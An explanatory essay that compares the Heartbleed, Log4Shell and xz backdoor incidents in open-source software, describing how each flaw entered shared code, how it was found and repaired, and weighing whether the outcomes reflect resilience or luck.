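# Whether surviving Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor shows resilience or luck

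## How the three flaws entered shared software and were found

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor are serious security flaws in free software that much of the internet runs on. They became public in April 2014, December 2021 and March 2024, respectively. Each could have let attackers read data from or take over a vast number of machines, but none led to the disaster many specialists feared.

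Some people take that outcome as evidence that the world finds and repairs flaws in shared software in time. Sceptics answer that two of the flaws sat in published code for years before anyone reported them, and that the third was found because one engineer wondered why his logins had become slow. If the sceptics are right, similar flaws may well sit unnoticed in other software now, and in the datasets and trained models that many AI systems share.

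### Mistakes and implants in shared components

A shared component is a piece of software, a dataset or a trained model that many separate systems build on, so one flaw in it reaches all of them. Few programmers write their own encryption or logging code. They use a library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can call, and the programs they build often become parts of larger ones. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, cite an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, code that anyone may read, copy and change.

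Sharing software components saves a lot of work but makes oversight harder. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major security incidents, warned in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the owner of a system may not know that it contains a vulnerable component. The component's developers usually cannot help, because they keep no list of who uses it. Volunteers did much of the work on all three components.

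A vulnerability is a flaw, usually an honest mistake, that an attacker can use. An implant is a hidden function that someone deliberately put into a component, and a backdoor is an implant that gives its maker access or control. Heartbleed and Log4Shell were vulnerabilities, while the xz backdoor was an implant.

A search that finds many accidental flaws may still miss a backdoor, because the person who planted it chose its location and wants it to stay hidden. Nobody is trying to hide a mistake, so a tester who happens on the right input will see the program misbehave. Once an accidental vulnerability becomes known, any attacker can use it, whereas the maker of a backdoor can keep others from using it. According to Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, the xz backdoor responded only to someone who held a particular cryptographic key.

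Dwell time is the time between the release of a flaw or implant and its public discovery. Somebody may have found the flaw or implant earlier and kept quiet, and in two of the three cases a few people knew of it about two weeks before the public did.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library for encrypted communication. Web servers use it to run TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS addresses, and so do many mail servers and devices for private networks. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) measured how far the flaw in OpenSSL had spread and explained how it worked.

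TLS has an optional heartbeat feature that lets one side of a connection check that the other is still there. It sends some data and a two-byte number giving the data's length, and the other side sends the same data back. OpenSSL's code copied the stated number of bytes into the reply without checking how much data had arrived. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017) gives an example in which a client sends the word "bird" but states its length as 500 bytes. A vulnerable server returns the four letters, followed by 496 bytes of whatever lay next to them in its memory.

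A two-byte number can go up to 65,535, so one request could draw out about 64 KB. An attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked without logging in. The memory might hold passwords, private messages or the server's secret key, which an attacker can use to pose as the site. When the Finnish security company Codenomicon tested the flaw on its own servers, it obtained secret keys, user names, passwords and emails. A malicious server could also read the memory of a client that connected to it. The repair was a single check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds its real length.

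The error entered OpenSSL with the heartbeat feature on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. The vulnerable versions included the feature by default, although most users did not need it. It was designed for a variant of TLS that runs over connections with no session management of their own, and ordinary web traffic already has other ways to check whether the other side is still responding.

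Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student and unpaid OpenSSL volunteer, wrote the code, and Stephen Henson, a member of the project's core team, reviewed it. Neither noticed the problem. After the disclosure, rumours spread that somebody had planted the flaw so that governments could spy through it, and Seggelmann gave an interview partly to deny them. "I missed validating a variable containing a length," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2014). No evidence has contradicted him, and programmers often make this kind of error. But the code would look the same if he had left out the check deliberately.

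Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, blamed OpenSSL's users as much as its developers. He wrote that thousands of large companies ran the software for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. That is slightly too strong, because such a review did find the flaw, though two years late.

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014. He later told a podcast, quoted in ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, that he had been doing "laborious auditing of OpenSSL", going through it "line by line". His main reason was that other people had found encryption bugs in the preceding weeks, including one in GnuTLS, a rival library, which suggested that this kind of software needed close review.

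Codenomicon found the same flaw twelve days later by a different method, fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input and checks for misbehaviour. The company sold a fuzzing tool, and its engineers were developing new tests for TLS, which they tried out on the latest versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS. The tool immediately flagged the only sign of trouble, which was that the server's replies were suspiciously large. Synopsys, which had absorbed Codenomicon's team by 2017, quotes its product manager as saying that a human would hardly have spotted this among hundreds of thousands of lines of test logs.

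Sources disagree by a day on when Codenomicon found Heartbleed. In *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, written for Finland's national cyber security centre, Eronen (2014) put the discovery at about 09:30 Finnish time on 3 April. It was still the evening of 2 April on the American west coast, which is probably why American accounts give the earlier date. Eronen also confirmed that Codenomicon had found the bug independently.

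Google had repaired its own servers on the day of Mehta's discovery and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 7 April the Finnish centre told OpenSSL of the second discovery. Two discoveries so close together suggested that more might follow, and the team published a corrected version and a security advisory that day. This was seventeen days after Mehta's discovery and almost twenty-five months after the release of the flawed version.

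Researchers found it hard to establish afterwards how many sites had been exposed, because nobody had paid attention to the heartbeat before the announcement and many large sites repaired their servers within hours, before they could be scanned. Codenomicon first guessed 66% of HTTPS sites, but that was the market share of the two web server programs that usually come with OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues improved on this by calculating a range. In their first scan of the million most popular websites, two days after disclosure, 60% of the sites that offered HTTPS supported the heartbeat, and 91% of those ran server software known to have been vulnerable. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of about 55%.

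The lower bound is based on which sites supported newer versions of TLS. OpenSSL added support for two newer versions in the same release that introduced the heartbeat, so a site that offered them before the disclosure, and ran server software that could have the flaw, almost certainly had it. A survey from that period found that 32.6% of sites offered the newer versions and that 72.7% of those ran such software, or 23.7% of all sites surveyed. This is the lower end of the estimate that 24–55% of popular HTTPS sites were exposed.

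Heartbleed affected at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites, including Google and Wikipedia. It also affected 74 distinct groups of devices and software packages. These included printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash-register system for pizzerias, which illustrates how widely a shared component can spread beyond the people who wrote it.

### Log4Shell

Most programs keep a running record of events such as failed logins and errors, and Log4j is a library that writes this record for Java programs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. Log4Shell is the common name for a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021.

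Before writing a log message to a file, Log4j could replace marked placeholders in the message with values it looked up. On 17 July 2013, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, an outside contributor submitted finished code for a new kind of lookup through JNDI, a standard Java interface for fetching objects by name from a directory server. The contributor wanted to make data easier to store and retrieve. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July for a trial version, 2.0-beta9. The general release followed in 2014.

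The placeholder could name any directory server, including one that an attacker ran. That server could answer with program code, which the Java program would load and run. Programs routinely log text from strangers, such as the user name someone types into a login form. To run code on a machine, an attacker therefore only had to send a line containing the placeholder to a program there that would log it. The attack needed no password and no action by any user. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw's severity 10.0 out of 10.

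Seggelmann's Heartbleed code failed to do what he intended, whereas Log4j's lookup feature did what its contributor asked for, and the mistake was letting untrusted text reach it. This difference affects how Log4Shell could have been found. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it, although an extensive audit might have. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have identified the problem in 2013, but the volunteers had no such person to call on.

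Outsiders could have made the connection later. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, two researchers showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code, and the Board lists related work from 2015, 2017 and 2019. These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight, because they concerned JNDI and Java in general, and a listener still had to know or check that Log4j passed logged text to JNDI. But the attack technique and the vulnerable code, which was in one of the most widely used Java libraries, were both public for more than five years, and there is no record of anyone connecting them.

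On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description of the Log4Shell flaw, the location of the code responsible and a working demonstration. Apache's developers began work on a repair within days. They worked in public, as the project always had, so anyone could see the proposed changes from 29 November. A candidate version followed on 6 December.

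The flaw became public before the official release of the fix, when BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an attack on the messaging service WeChat on 9 December. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which released a corrected version the next day, earlier than planned. The Board thought it reasonable to guess that BoundaryX, or somebody connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the repair in the candidate version, but could not verify this.

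Nobody knew how many machines were at risk. Developers had downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. Those counts leave out commercial products, where Log4j was often nested several components deep. The Board wrote of hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files without losing data, built around a library called liblzma. Ordinary users rarely encounter it, but Lins and colleagues list its use in the Linux kernel and in the programs that install software on major Linux distributions. (A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separate components.) Lasse Collin had worked on the project since 2005, at first with some help, and by 2021 he was maintaining it more or less alone.

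On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first small contribution to the project's mailing list, a file of settings for text editors. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses emails and project records to reconstruct what came next. More contributions followed, and they seem sound even in retrospect. From April 2022, messages under other unfamiliar names began to pressure Collin. A "Jigar Kumar" complained that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had by then accepted four of Jia Tan's changes. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. A "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

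Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the mailing list that this was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases, and Cox thinks the attacker probably invented the complainers to pressure Collin.

By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was adding changes to the project directly. As co-maintainer, Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to add code (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023, Jia Tan built and published a release and became the contact for bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing important open-source software.

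Przymus and Durieux examined all 1,020 recorded changes in the project's history and classified Jia Tan's. Most of Jia Tan's changes were documentation and translation, which need little expertise, attract little scrutiny and keep a contributor visible. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions more actively than Collin did. Only eight of the changes were malicious, all from 2024, so for most of the twenty-nine-month campaign an inspector would have found a helpful volunteer.

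The purpose of some contributions remains unclear. In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed a feature that speeds up one of the library's functions, and the backdoor later depended on it. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether this was a genuine improvement. It looks more suspicious in light of Cox's timeline, in which Jansen reappears in March 2024 to press Debian to adopt the infected version. In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a safer function with a less safe one in a different project, libarchive. The project accepted the change without comment, and Lins and colleagues could not tell whether it was related to the attack. Had it been harmful, it would have looked like an ordinary vulnerability.

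Jia Tan published the backdoor in xz 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and a revised backdoor in 5.6.1 on 9 March. The release date is not in dispute, but Cox dates the arrival of the malicious files in the project to 23 February, while Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change to 22 January. Jia Tan then tried to get these versions into the big distributions, writing to a Fedora developer within days and asking Ubuntu on 28 March to take 5.6.1.

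The target was not compression. It was SSH, the service through which administrators log in to distant machines, which on most Linux servers means a program called OpenSSH. OpenSSH does not use liblzma. The link between them came about in steps, none of which had anything to do with Jia Tan:

1. Linux distributions commonly use a program called systemd to start services and keep track of them. A service can notify systemd when it is ready.
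2. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it sends this notice. To do so, it loads a helper library, libsystemd.
3. libsystemd in turn depends on liblzma. When the SSH service starts, the compression library therefore loads with it, into the same running program.

Because the backdoor ran inside OpenSSH, it could replace one of the functions that check a visitor's cryptographic key. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then send a command at the start of a connection, and the server would run it with full administrator rights before any login. Logins worked as usual for everyone else. Distributions that leave OpenSSH unmodified, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, escaped this attack because their OpenSSH was never linked to the xz library.

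Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database who worked at Microsoft, noticed the effects on machines running Debian's development version. SSH logins were taking a surprising amount of processor time, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors had been reporting problems in liblzma. He timed login attempts under a user name that did not exist. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse the login with the old version of the library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. Most of the extra half second came from the backdoor searching the program's memory as it prepared to take over.

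Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. He traced the slowdown further and found that the problem was in the xz project's own releases. He privately warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, the day of Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu, and published his findings on a public security mailing list the next day. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, judged that the person making the changes was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in. He thought a break-in was less likely because the same person had been discussing supposed fixes for the symptoms on several mailing lists.

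By then the infected versions had reached Debian's development and testing branches and Fedora's pre-release versions, which enthusiasts and developers run but most companies do not. The backdoor therefore reached few systems, though it was intended for servers running two of the largest families of Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker timed the work for the next stable releases from Red Hat and Debian. Red Hat's came out on 30 April, a month after Freund's message.

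### The three cases compared

The dwell times below run from first release to public disclosure. For Log4Shell, the interval is close to eight years and five months if counted from the day the team accepted the code, and between seven and eight years if counted from the general release in 2014. The short dwell time for xz is not evidence that planted flaws are found faster than accidental ones, because it is a single case and the table can include only flaws that somebody has found.

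| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake or implant | Mistake: a missing length check | Mistake: a feature open to untrusted text | Implant: a backdoor by a trusted co-maintainer |
| Dwell time | Almost 25 months | Seven to eight years from general release | 34 days |
| Reach | 24–55% of popular HTTPS sites, plus many devices | Possibly hundreds of millions of devices | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions |
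| Manner of discovery | Line-by-line audit at Google; independently, a fuzzing tool at Codenomicon | Report from a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud | A database developer looking into slow logins and memory errors |

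## The case that the outcome shows resilience

People who see resilience in these incidents mean that those who build and run shared software recover quickly from a flaw and are better prepared for the next one. They don't claim that the software was sound. A system can be resilient in this sense and still regularly produce serious flaws, so the relevant evidence is what people did after someone noticed a problem.

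### Openness and the "many eyeballs" argument

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the open-source saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in the 1990s and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Heartbleed made the claim harder to defend, because anyone could have read the faulty code for two years. In April 2024, about two weeks after Freund's message, a co-founder of Tidelift, a company that pays people to maintain open-source packages, revived the argument, saying that "xz shows the open source model working."

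Jia Tan went to great lengths to hide the xz backdoor, but an outsider still found it because he could inspect the code. If someone had put the same effort into getting a job at a commercial software company and slipping an implant into its private code, the company's staff would have reviewed the changes, but hardly anyone else could have seen them. Tidelift thinks the implant would very probably have spread widely and done damage before anyone noticed.

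Openness helped Freund trace the slow logins to the xz project's own releases. He could have noticed the half-second delay just as easily in a closed product, but then he could only have reported it to the vendor and waited. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) accepted that luck played a large part, but added that "chance favors the prepared development community". His main argument is that free-software developers never have to accept that a system just behaves strangely, because they have built an environment in which they can dig down to the cause.

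A reader commenting under Corbet's article argued that it takes only one person to spot a problem, and others then make it easy to solve. In this view, the defenders have to get lucky only once, while the attacker has to stay lucky every time.

Events at SUSE, the company behind one of the large Linux distributions, fit that account well. Mueller (2024), in *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor*, recalls that a few days before the public announcement, the company's security team got a hint that something was odd about the new xz releases. Once they knew to look, he and the team soon found test files that no test used and a burst of unreviewed changes just before a major release. But Mueller himself had packaged the infected version for openSUSE, and had looked at it and seen nothing wrong. He admits that without the hint he would easily have disregarded the odd change in the build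 script.

That is the weak point of Linus's law, which doesn't predict how long it will take the first person to notice a flaw. Mueller thinks the law probably holds to some extent for projects that attract enough skilled people, but he called the little-noticed xz project "the perfect blind spot". The modification that connected OpenSSH to the xz library was even less visible. Distributions had carried it as a private addition for nearly ten years, without the scrutiny that OpenSSH's own developers would probably have given it.

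Tidelift offered no evidence for its claim about closed software. The best-known comparable case is SolarWinds, which in 2020 sent customers closed network-management software containing a backdoor that intruders had inserted. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the intruders had access to the company's systems for about fourteen months. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, raised the alarm. This supports Tidelift's claim, but one case on each side is weak evidence.

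The comparison also leaves out how the attacker got in. Jia Tan did it through a mailing list and patience, without a job interview or proof of identity. Openness made the backdoor easier to find but also much easier to plant, and Tidelift counts only the first effect. Corbet considers willingness to accept help from strangers one of free software's strengths, and points out that well-paid maintainers welcome such help too.

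### The speed of repair

The evidence on repair is stronger, and the best of it comes from Heartbleed, because researchers scanned the internet repeatedly in the weeks after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found that only five of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable 22 hours after disclosure. After 48 hours, none of the top 500 were. Among sites in the top million that offered HTTPS, the vulnerable share fell over the same 48 hours from somewhere between 24% and 55% to 11%, which means operators had repaired roughly half to four-fifths of the exposed sites. They did so even though the announcement was badly coordinated and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, among others, had no advance warning.

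The vulnerable share of the top million sites fell to 3.1% by 4 June, but most of that drop came in the first two weeks, after which progress stalled. Repair depended heavily on a few companies. Ten networks, nearly all run by hosting or cloud providers, held more than half of the vulnerable servers found in the first internet-wide scan. When several of these companies patched in bulk, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day.

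Patching a server stopped the leak, but a secret key that had already leaked remained usable until the operator created a new one, obtained a new certificate (the file that certifies that a key belongs to a site) and had the old certificate revoked. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, though 73% of vulnerable servers were patched in that time. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. So fewer than one in eleven of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours had both created a new key and obtained a certificate for it.

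These figures make operators as a whole look worse than they were, because the sample includes only sites that were still vulnerable after two days. All but seven of the vulnerable sites in the top 100 had new certificates within a couple of weeks. Keeping the old key also did no harm if nobody had stolen it, although the operator usually couldn't know that. Still, most of the slower operators applied the patch, which everyone was talking about, but didn't replace their certificates, which took some understanding of how certificates work.

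Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether emailing the operators of vulnerable networks would increase patching. Three weeks after disclosure, they collected about 4,600 contact addresses for these networks and split them at random into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had begun to patch, 47% more than the 26.8% in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. The emails seem to have mainly sped up patching, because the second group caught up after its own email and both levelled off at around 57%.

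A contact counted as having begun patching once one machine on its list was safe, so the share that patched every machine was probably lower. The experiment also left out printers, firewalls and similar devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines and which their owners often had no means of patching. Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey. All had known about Heartbleed and already done some repairs, but they had missed the remaining vulnerable machines in their own scans or did not control them directly. An optimist would find this encouraging, because it is easier to help owners find machines they missed than to persuade indifferent owners to patch.

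All these measurements start at disclosure. A site that installed the flawed OpenSSL on its release day and patched it two days after the announcement was exposed for about 756 days, and quick repair could affect only the last two. Those two days were unusually dangerous because the flaw was public. Fast repair is therefore a good defence against the rush of attacks after an announcement, but it does nothing about earlier attacks by someone who found the flaw and kept quiet.

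There are no comparable scans for Log4Shell, but the Cyber Safety Review Board examined the response and listed what it thought had gone right. The Alibaba engineer reported the flaw responsibly, Apache recognised how serious it was and produced an upgrade, and companies and governments quickly put out guidance and tools. Within four days of disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, was running a public list of affected products with contributions from outside researchers. A week after disclosure, it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. The Board was also somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

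According to the same review, one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about as much as sixteen people work in a year. Researchers kept finding further flaws in Log4j, so Apache released four upgrades in December alone and many teams had to repeat their work. Teams put off other urgent jobs, including fixing other vulnerabilities, and the Board worried that burnout would drive people out of the profession. It concluded that few organisations could respond as well as the best had. Some organisations already used software bills of materials, which list a program's components and should make Log4j easy to find, but none that the Board heard from had used them for this.

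The xz backdoor prompted a more impressive repair, on a smaller scale. Mueller's team realised that openSUSE had used the infected library to unpack the source code of its compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. If the backdoor had altered the compiler, nothing built with it could be trusted. The team threw away every package built with the suspect tools and rebuilt them from a safe backup, without waiting for a full analysis. This took little human work because openSUSE regularly practises rebuilding itself from scratch. openSUSE released the updates before the public announcement.

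Another serious flaw, Java4Shell, provided a new test in November 2026. Its details leaked before the planned announcement, a month after the same research firm had a similar leak with a flaw called PHP2Shell (Kershaw, 2026, *This Week In Security*). On 19 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw while Cisco, Red Hat and others worked on fixes. Nobody had confirmed a successful attack by then. The leak resembles what happened to Log4j, and suggests that keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready has not become easier.

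### Copies that outlived the repair

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Five years on, that looks about right. The best figures come from Sonatype, which has unusually good data because it runs the main download site for Java components. It also sells tools for managing those components, which gives it a reason to emphasize the danger.

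| Period | Share of Log4j downloads with the flaw |
|---|---|
| At disclosure, December 2021 | More than 99% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2024 | 13% |
| 2025 | About 13% |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% |

SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives the figures for 2022 and 2024. For 2025, Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counts about 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million, with the vulnerable share ranging from 8% to 29% across the ten countries with the most developers. Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026) gives the figures for the start and for 2026. In the newest count, 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads, or 10.3%, were vulnerable.

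The curve has the same shape as the one for Heartbleed, with a steep fall and then a long flat stretch. SC Media mistakenly described the 13% as a share of active installations, but Sonatype counts downloads. Automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and a vulnerable copy may end up somewhere no attacker can reach, so the table doesn't give the number of exposed machines. It does show that developers are still building the flaw into software years after a safe version became available, which is worse than failing to clean up old machines.

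Old copies of vulnerable software still give attackers a way in. In October 2026 the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported that an intruder had used a five-year-old vulnerability to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents (Antipov 2026, *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов*). The article is tagged Log4Shell. Investigators had not yet found signs of mass copying.

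The xz backdoor has survived too, in Docker images. These are ready-made bundles of a program and the operating-system files it needs, and developers often build new images on top of old ones. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reports finding the backdoor in 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public collection, more than a year after Freund's message. Including images built on those brought the total to more than 35. Some were the newest version available. Binarly checked only Debian-based images in a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, so the true number is probably higher.

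TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reported that Debian declined to take down its backdoored Docker images, calling them "historical artifacts". Debian has a point, because an attacker would need the backdoor's key and access to a machine running SSH from one of these images, and few people would have reason to set one up that way. The leftover vulnerable copies of Log4j are much more worrying, because anyone can attack them.

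### Defences built after each incident

Optimists also argue that every shock leaves the defences stronger. Heartbleed is their best example. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other shared software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on neglected projects, including OpenSSL. More than a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Google launched OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service, in 2016. By Google's count, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation took over the Initiative's role in 2020.

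The thirteen thousand vulnerabilities repaired through OSS-Fuzz are probably the best single piece of evidence for this part of the case. But OSS-Fuzz is mainly a response to Heartbleed, the only one of the three flaws that a fuzzer caught. Apache's developers thought automated testing could not have found Log4Shell, and OSS-Fuzz's reports about xz went to Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the backdoor.

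The response to xz has a similar limit. It brought new attention to reproducible builds, a long-running effort to ensure that everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Outsiders can then check that nobody tampered with the program after the source was written. That check would expose a corrupted build machine, but two honest people who built the infected xz release would have got the same infected library. Comparing the release files with the project's public code would have revealed the small piece that activated the backdoor. Mueller calls even that comparison a distraction, because 99.9% of the backdoor was already in the public code and Jia Tan could have hidden the rest there just as easily. The Open Source Security Foundation at first suggested that part of the trouble was that xz lacked the foundation's "best practices" badge. Corbet thought a badge was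 unlikely to prevent the next attack, and noted that the foundation had since changed its statement.

Funding has arrived more slowly than tools. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues wrote that OpenSSL received negligible support and that the community needed to find a way to fund such projects. Eight years later, the Board found open-source volunteers "thinly-resourced" and recommended more investment, including a trial of paid maintenance for critical software. Two years after that, the xz backdoor came in through an unpaid maintainer who had said he was struggling. Mueller asks whether distributions should treat such projects as real suppliers, with contracts and agreed payment. The first grants did help OpenSSL, but the same problem was identified three times in ten years, which counts against the claim that people learn from each shock.

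Governments arguably learned more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reworked how it handles vulnerabilities after serious flaws in Microsoft's email server software in early 2021, and it used the new scoring system and procedures throughout the Log4j response. In November 2021, about five weeks before Log4Shell became public, CISA started a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use and required federal agencies to fix everything on it. It added Log4Shell within a day. Both agencies had prepared after one emergency and used that preparation in another, which is what the optimists mean by resilience.

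Companies are also repairing flaws faster. Sonatype's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line* follows a fixed group of business customers and finds that the median age of their unresolved vulnerabilities fell by more than half between January 2024 and May 2026. Yet the average application in the group carried 4.31 times as much critical and high-severity risk in June 2026 as four years earlier, because people, increasingly with AI's help, are discovering flaws faster than companies can fix them. Some of that increase is good news, because the flaws already existed and a company can repair only those it knows about.

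Corbet suggests that the xz attack may itself be a sign of progress. Few people are known to have tried to plant a backdoor in core free software, perhaps because attackers could always exploit an ordinary vulnerability with far less risk of exposure. If years of testing and safer programming have made such vulnerabilities scarcer, some attackers may have had to turn to slow, risky campaigns like Jia Tan's. Corbet calls the idea "possibly entirely wishful". Sonatype's figures show little sign that serious vulnerabilities have become scarcer, and the list of known backdoors would be just as short if attackers had planted others and hidden them better.

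## The case that the outcome was luck

People who credit luck mostly accept that operators repaired their systems quickly. They argue that nobody can repair a flaw before somebody finds it, and that finding these flaws depended on chance. The xz backdoor is their best example, partly because Freund, who found it, also describes the discovery as chance.

### How Freund came to look

On the day of the disclosure, a reader of the Linux news site LWN wrote that the world had escaped disaster because someone's login had slowed down enough to make him curious. Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, replied that he hadn't noticed anything while logging in. He briefly described what had happened and said it "really required a lot of coincidences". The slow-login story persisted after his correction, and Just Security's *Software Backdoor is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity*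 tells it twice.

Freund gave a longer account on 8 April to Leventhal and Cantrill (2024), who host a podcast about computer engineering. He had worked on PostgreSQL for about fifteen years, much of that time on its performance. In March he was testing a colleague's change meant to speed up reading from disk. They wanted to be sure that it didn't slow down queries whose data was already in memory. He was trying to measure a difference of only 1–2%, which anything else running on the machine can hide. His results varied too much from run to run, so he checked what else was using the processor and saw SSH processes appear now and then, taking more time than they should.

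The machine was connected directly to the internet, where automated programs constantly try to guess SSH logins. A server normally rejects these attempts almost at once, but the backdoor added about half a second of work to each one. The clue to the backdoor therefore came from other people's failed break-ins.

The benchmarks ran for several hours, and he saw the odd processes more than once before he looked into them. He then dropped the investigation and picked it up again a couple of times. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, pointed to liblzma, a library that an SSH login has no obvious reason to use. At first he thought the profiler's output was wrong.

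He changed his mind when he remembered that a few weeks earlier, after a routine package update, his automated PostgreSQL tests had begun to report memory errors. He had gone travelling before he could work out why. Now he saw that the same library was involved both times. He told the podcast he wasn't sure he would have investigated without the earlier errors.

Even then he nearly failed to trace the problem. He tried to reproduce it by building the library himself, but happened to use a copy that GitHub had generated from the project's public code. That copy worked normally because only the official release files contained the code that activated the backdoor.

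Freund's skills and temperament also contributed to the discovery. He told the podcast that his performance work had given him a good starting point for finding such problems, and that it bothers him when he can't explain why something is using the processor. Many engineers would have shut down the SSH service and carried on with the benchmark. It was lucky that someone like him was running Debian's development version on a machine open to the internet, while measuring something that sensitive, during the five weeks when the infected releases were in circulation.

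The symptoms were lucky too, because they came from the attacker's poor workmanship. A backdoor doesn't have to slow each login by half a second or cause memory errors, and anyone planning a similar attack can read Freund's account and test for both before release. Just Security adds that the professionals who are supposed to vet software had no part in the discovery. That is a little harsh on SUSE's security team, which had a hint that something was odd, but the people who packaged xz for the distributions did let it through.

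### Schneier's inference

The security writer Bruce Schneier drew a much wider conclusion. Four days after the disclosure, Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, wrote that other people must also have tried to plant backdoors in software the internet depends on. Given how lucky the detection had been, he continued, "I believe this kind of operation has been successful in the past." He didn't spell out the argument, but it seems to go like this:

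1. Freund found the backdoor by accident.
2. Accidents like that are rare, so a similar operation would probably escape notice.
3. Other people have attempted similar operations.
4. Some of those attempts have therefore probably succeeded, and nobody knows about them.

The first step is roughly right, though Schneier overstates how accidental the discovery was. His *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* calls Freund an unpaid volunteer who "stumbled on" the backdoor in his spare time. By Freund's account, he was testing a colleague's work for a project that several people had pursued for years, and he specialised in finding small slowdowns.

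The second step depends on the unstated premise that nobody would have found the backdoor except by accident. Freund needed all of his coincidences to find it on 28 March, but somebody would have found it eventually without them if other safeguards would have caught it later. His luck is not evidence about whether those safeguards worked.

An early discovery of a flaw hides the later ones it makes unnecessary, and Heartbleed shows how easily this can happen. Google told the OpenSSL team about the flaw on 1 April 2014. If the team had announced it that day, Codenomicon's engineers would have read about it instead of finding it themselves a day or two later. Mehta's line-by-line reading would then look like the only thing that could have exposed the flaw, and a commentator could have made the same argument about Heartbleed that Schneier made about xz.

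Schneier could fairly reply that nobody should assume there is a working smoke detector either. His inference is only as strong as the claim that nothing else would have caught the backdoor. That claim is about one piece of software, so it can be investigated.

The inference also needs the third step, because if xz was the only operation of its kind, nobody has missed any others, however poor the chance of catching it was. In his essay, Schneier asks whether a dozen or a hundred attempts to pressure maintainers might be under way, and says it "seems impossible" that xz was unique. His only evidence is the incident itself, but the guess is reasonable, since a group patient enough to spend more than two years on one library would have had good reason to work on several at once.

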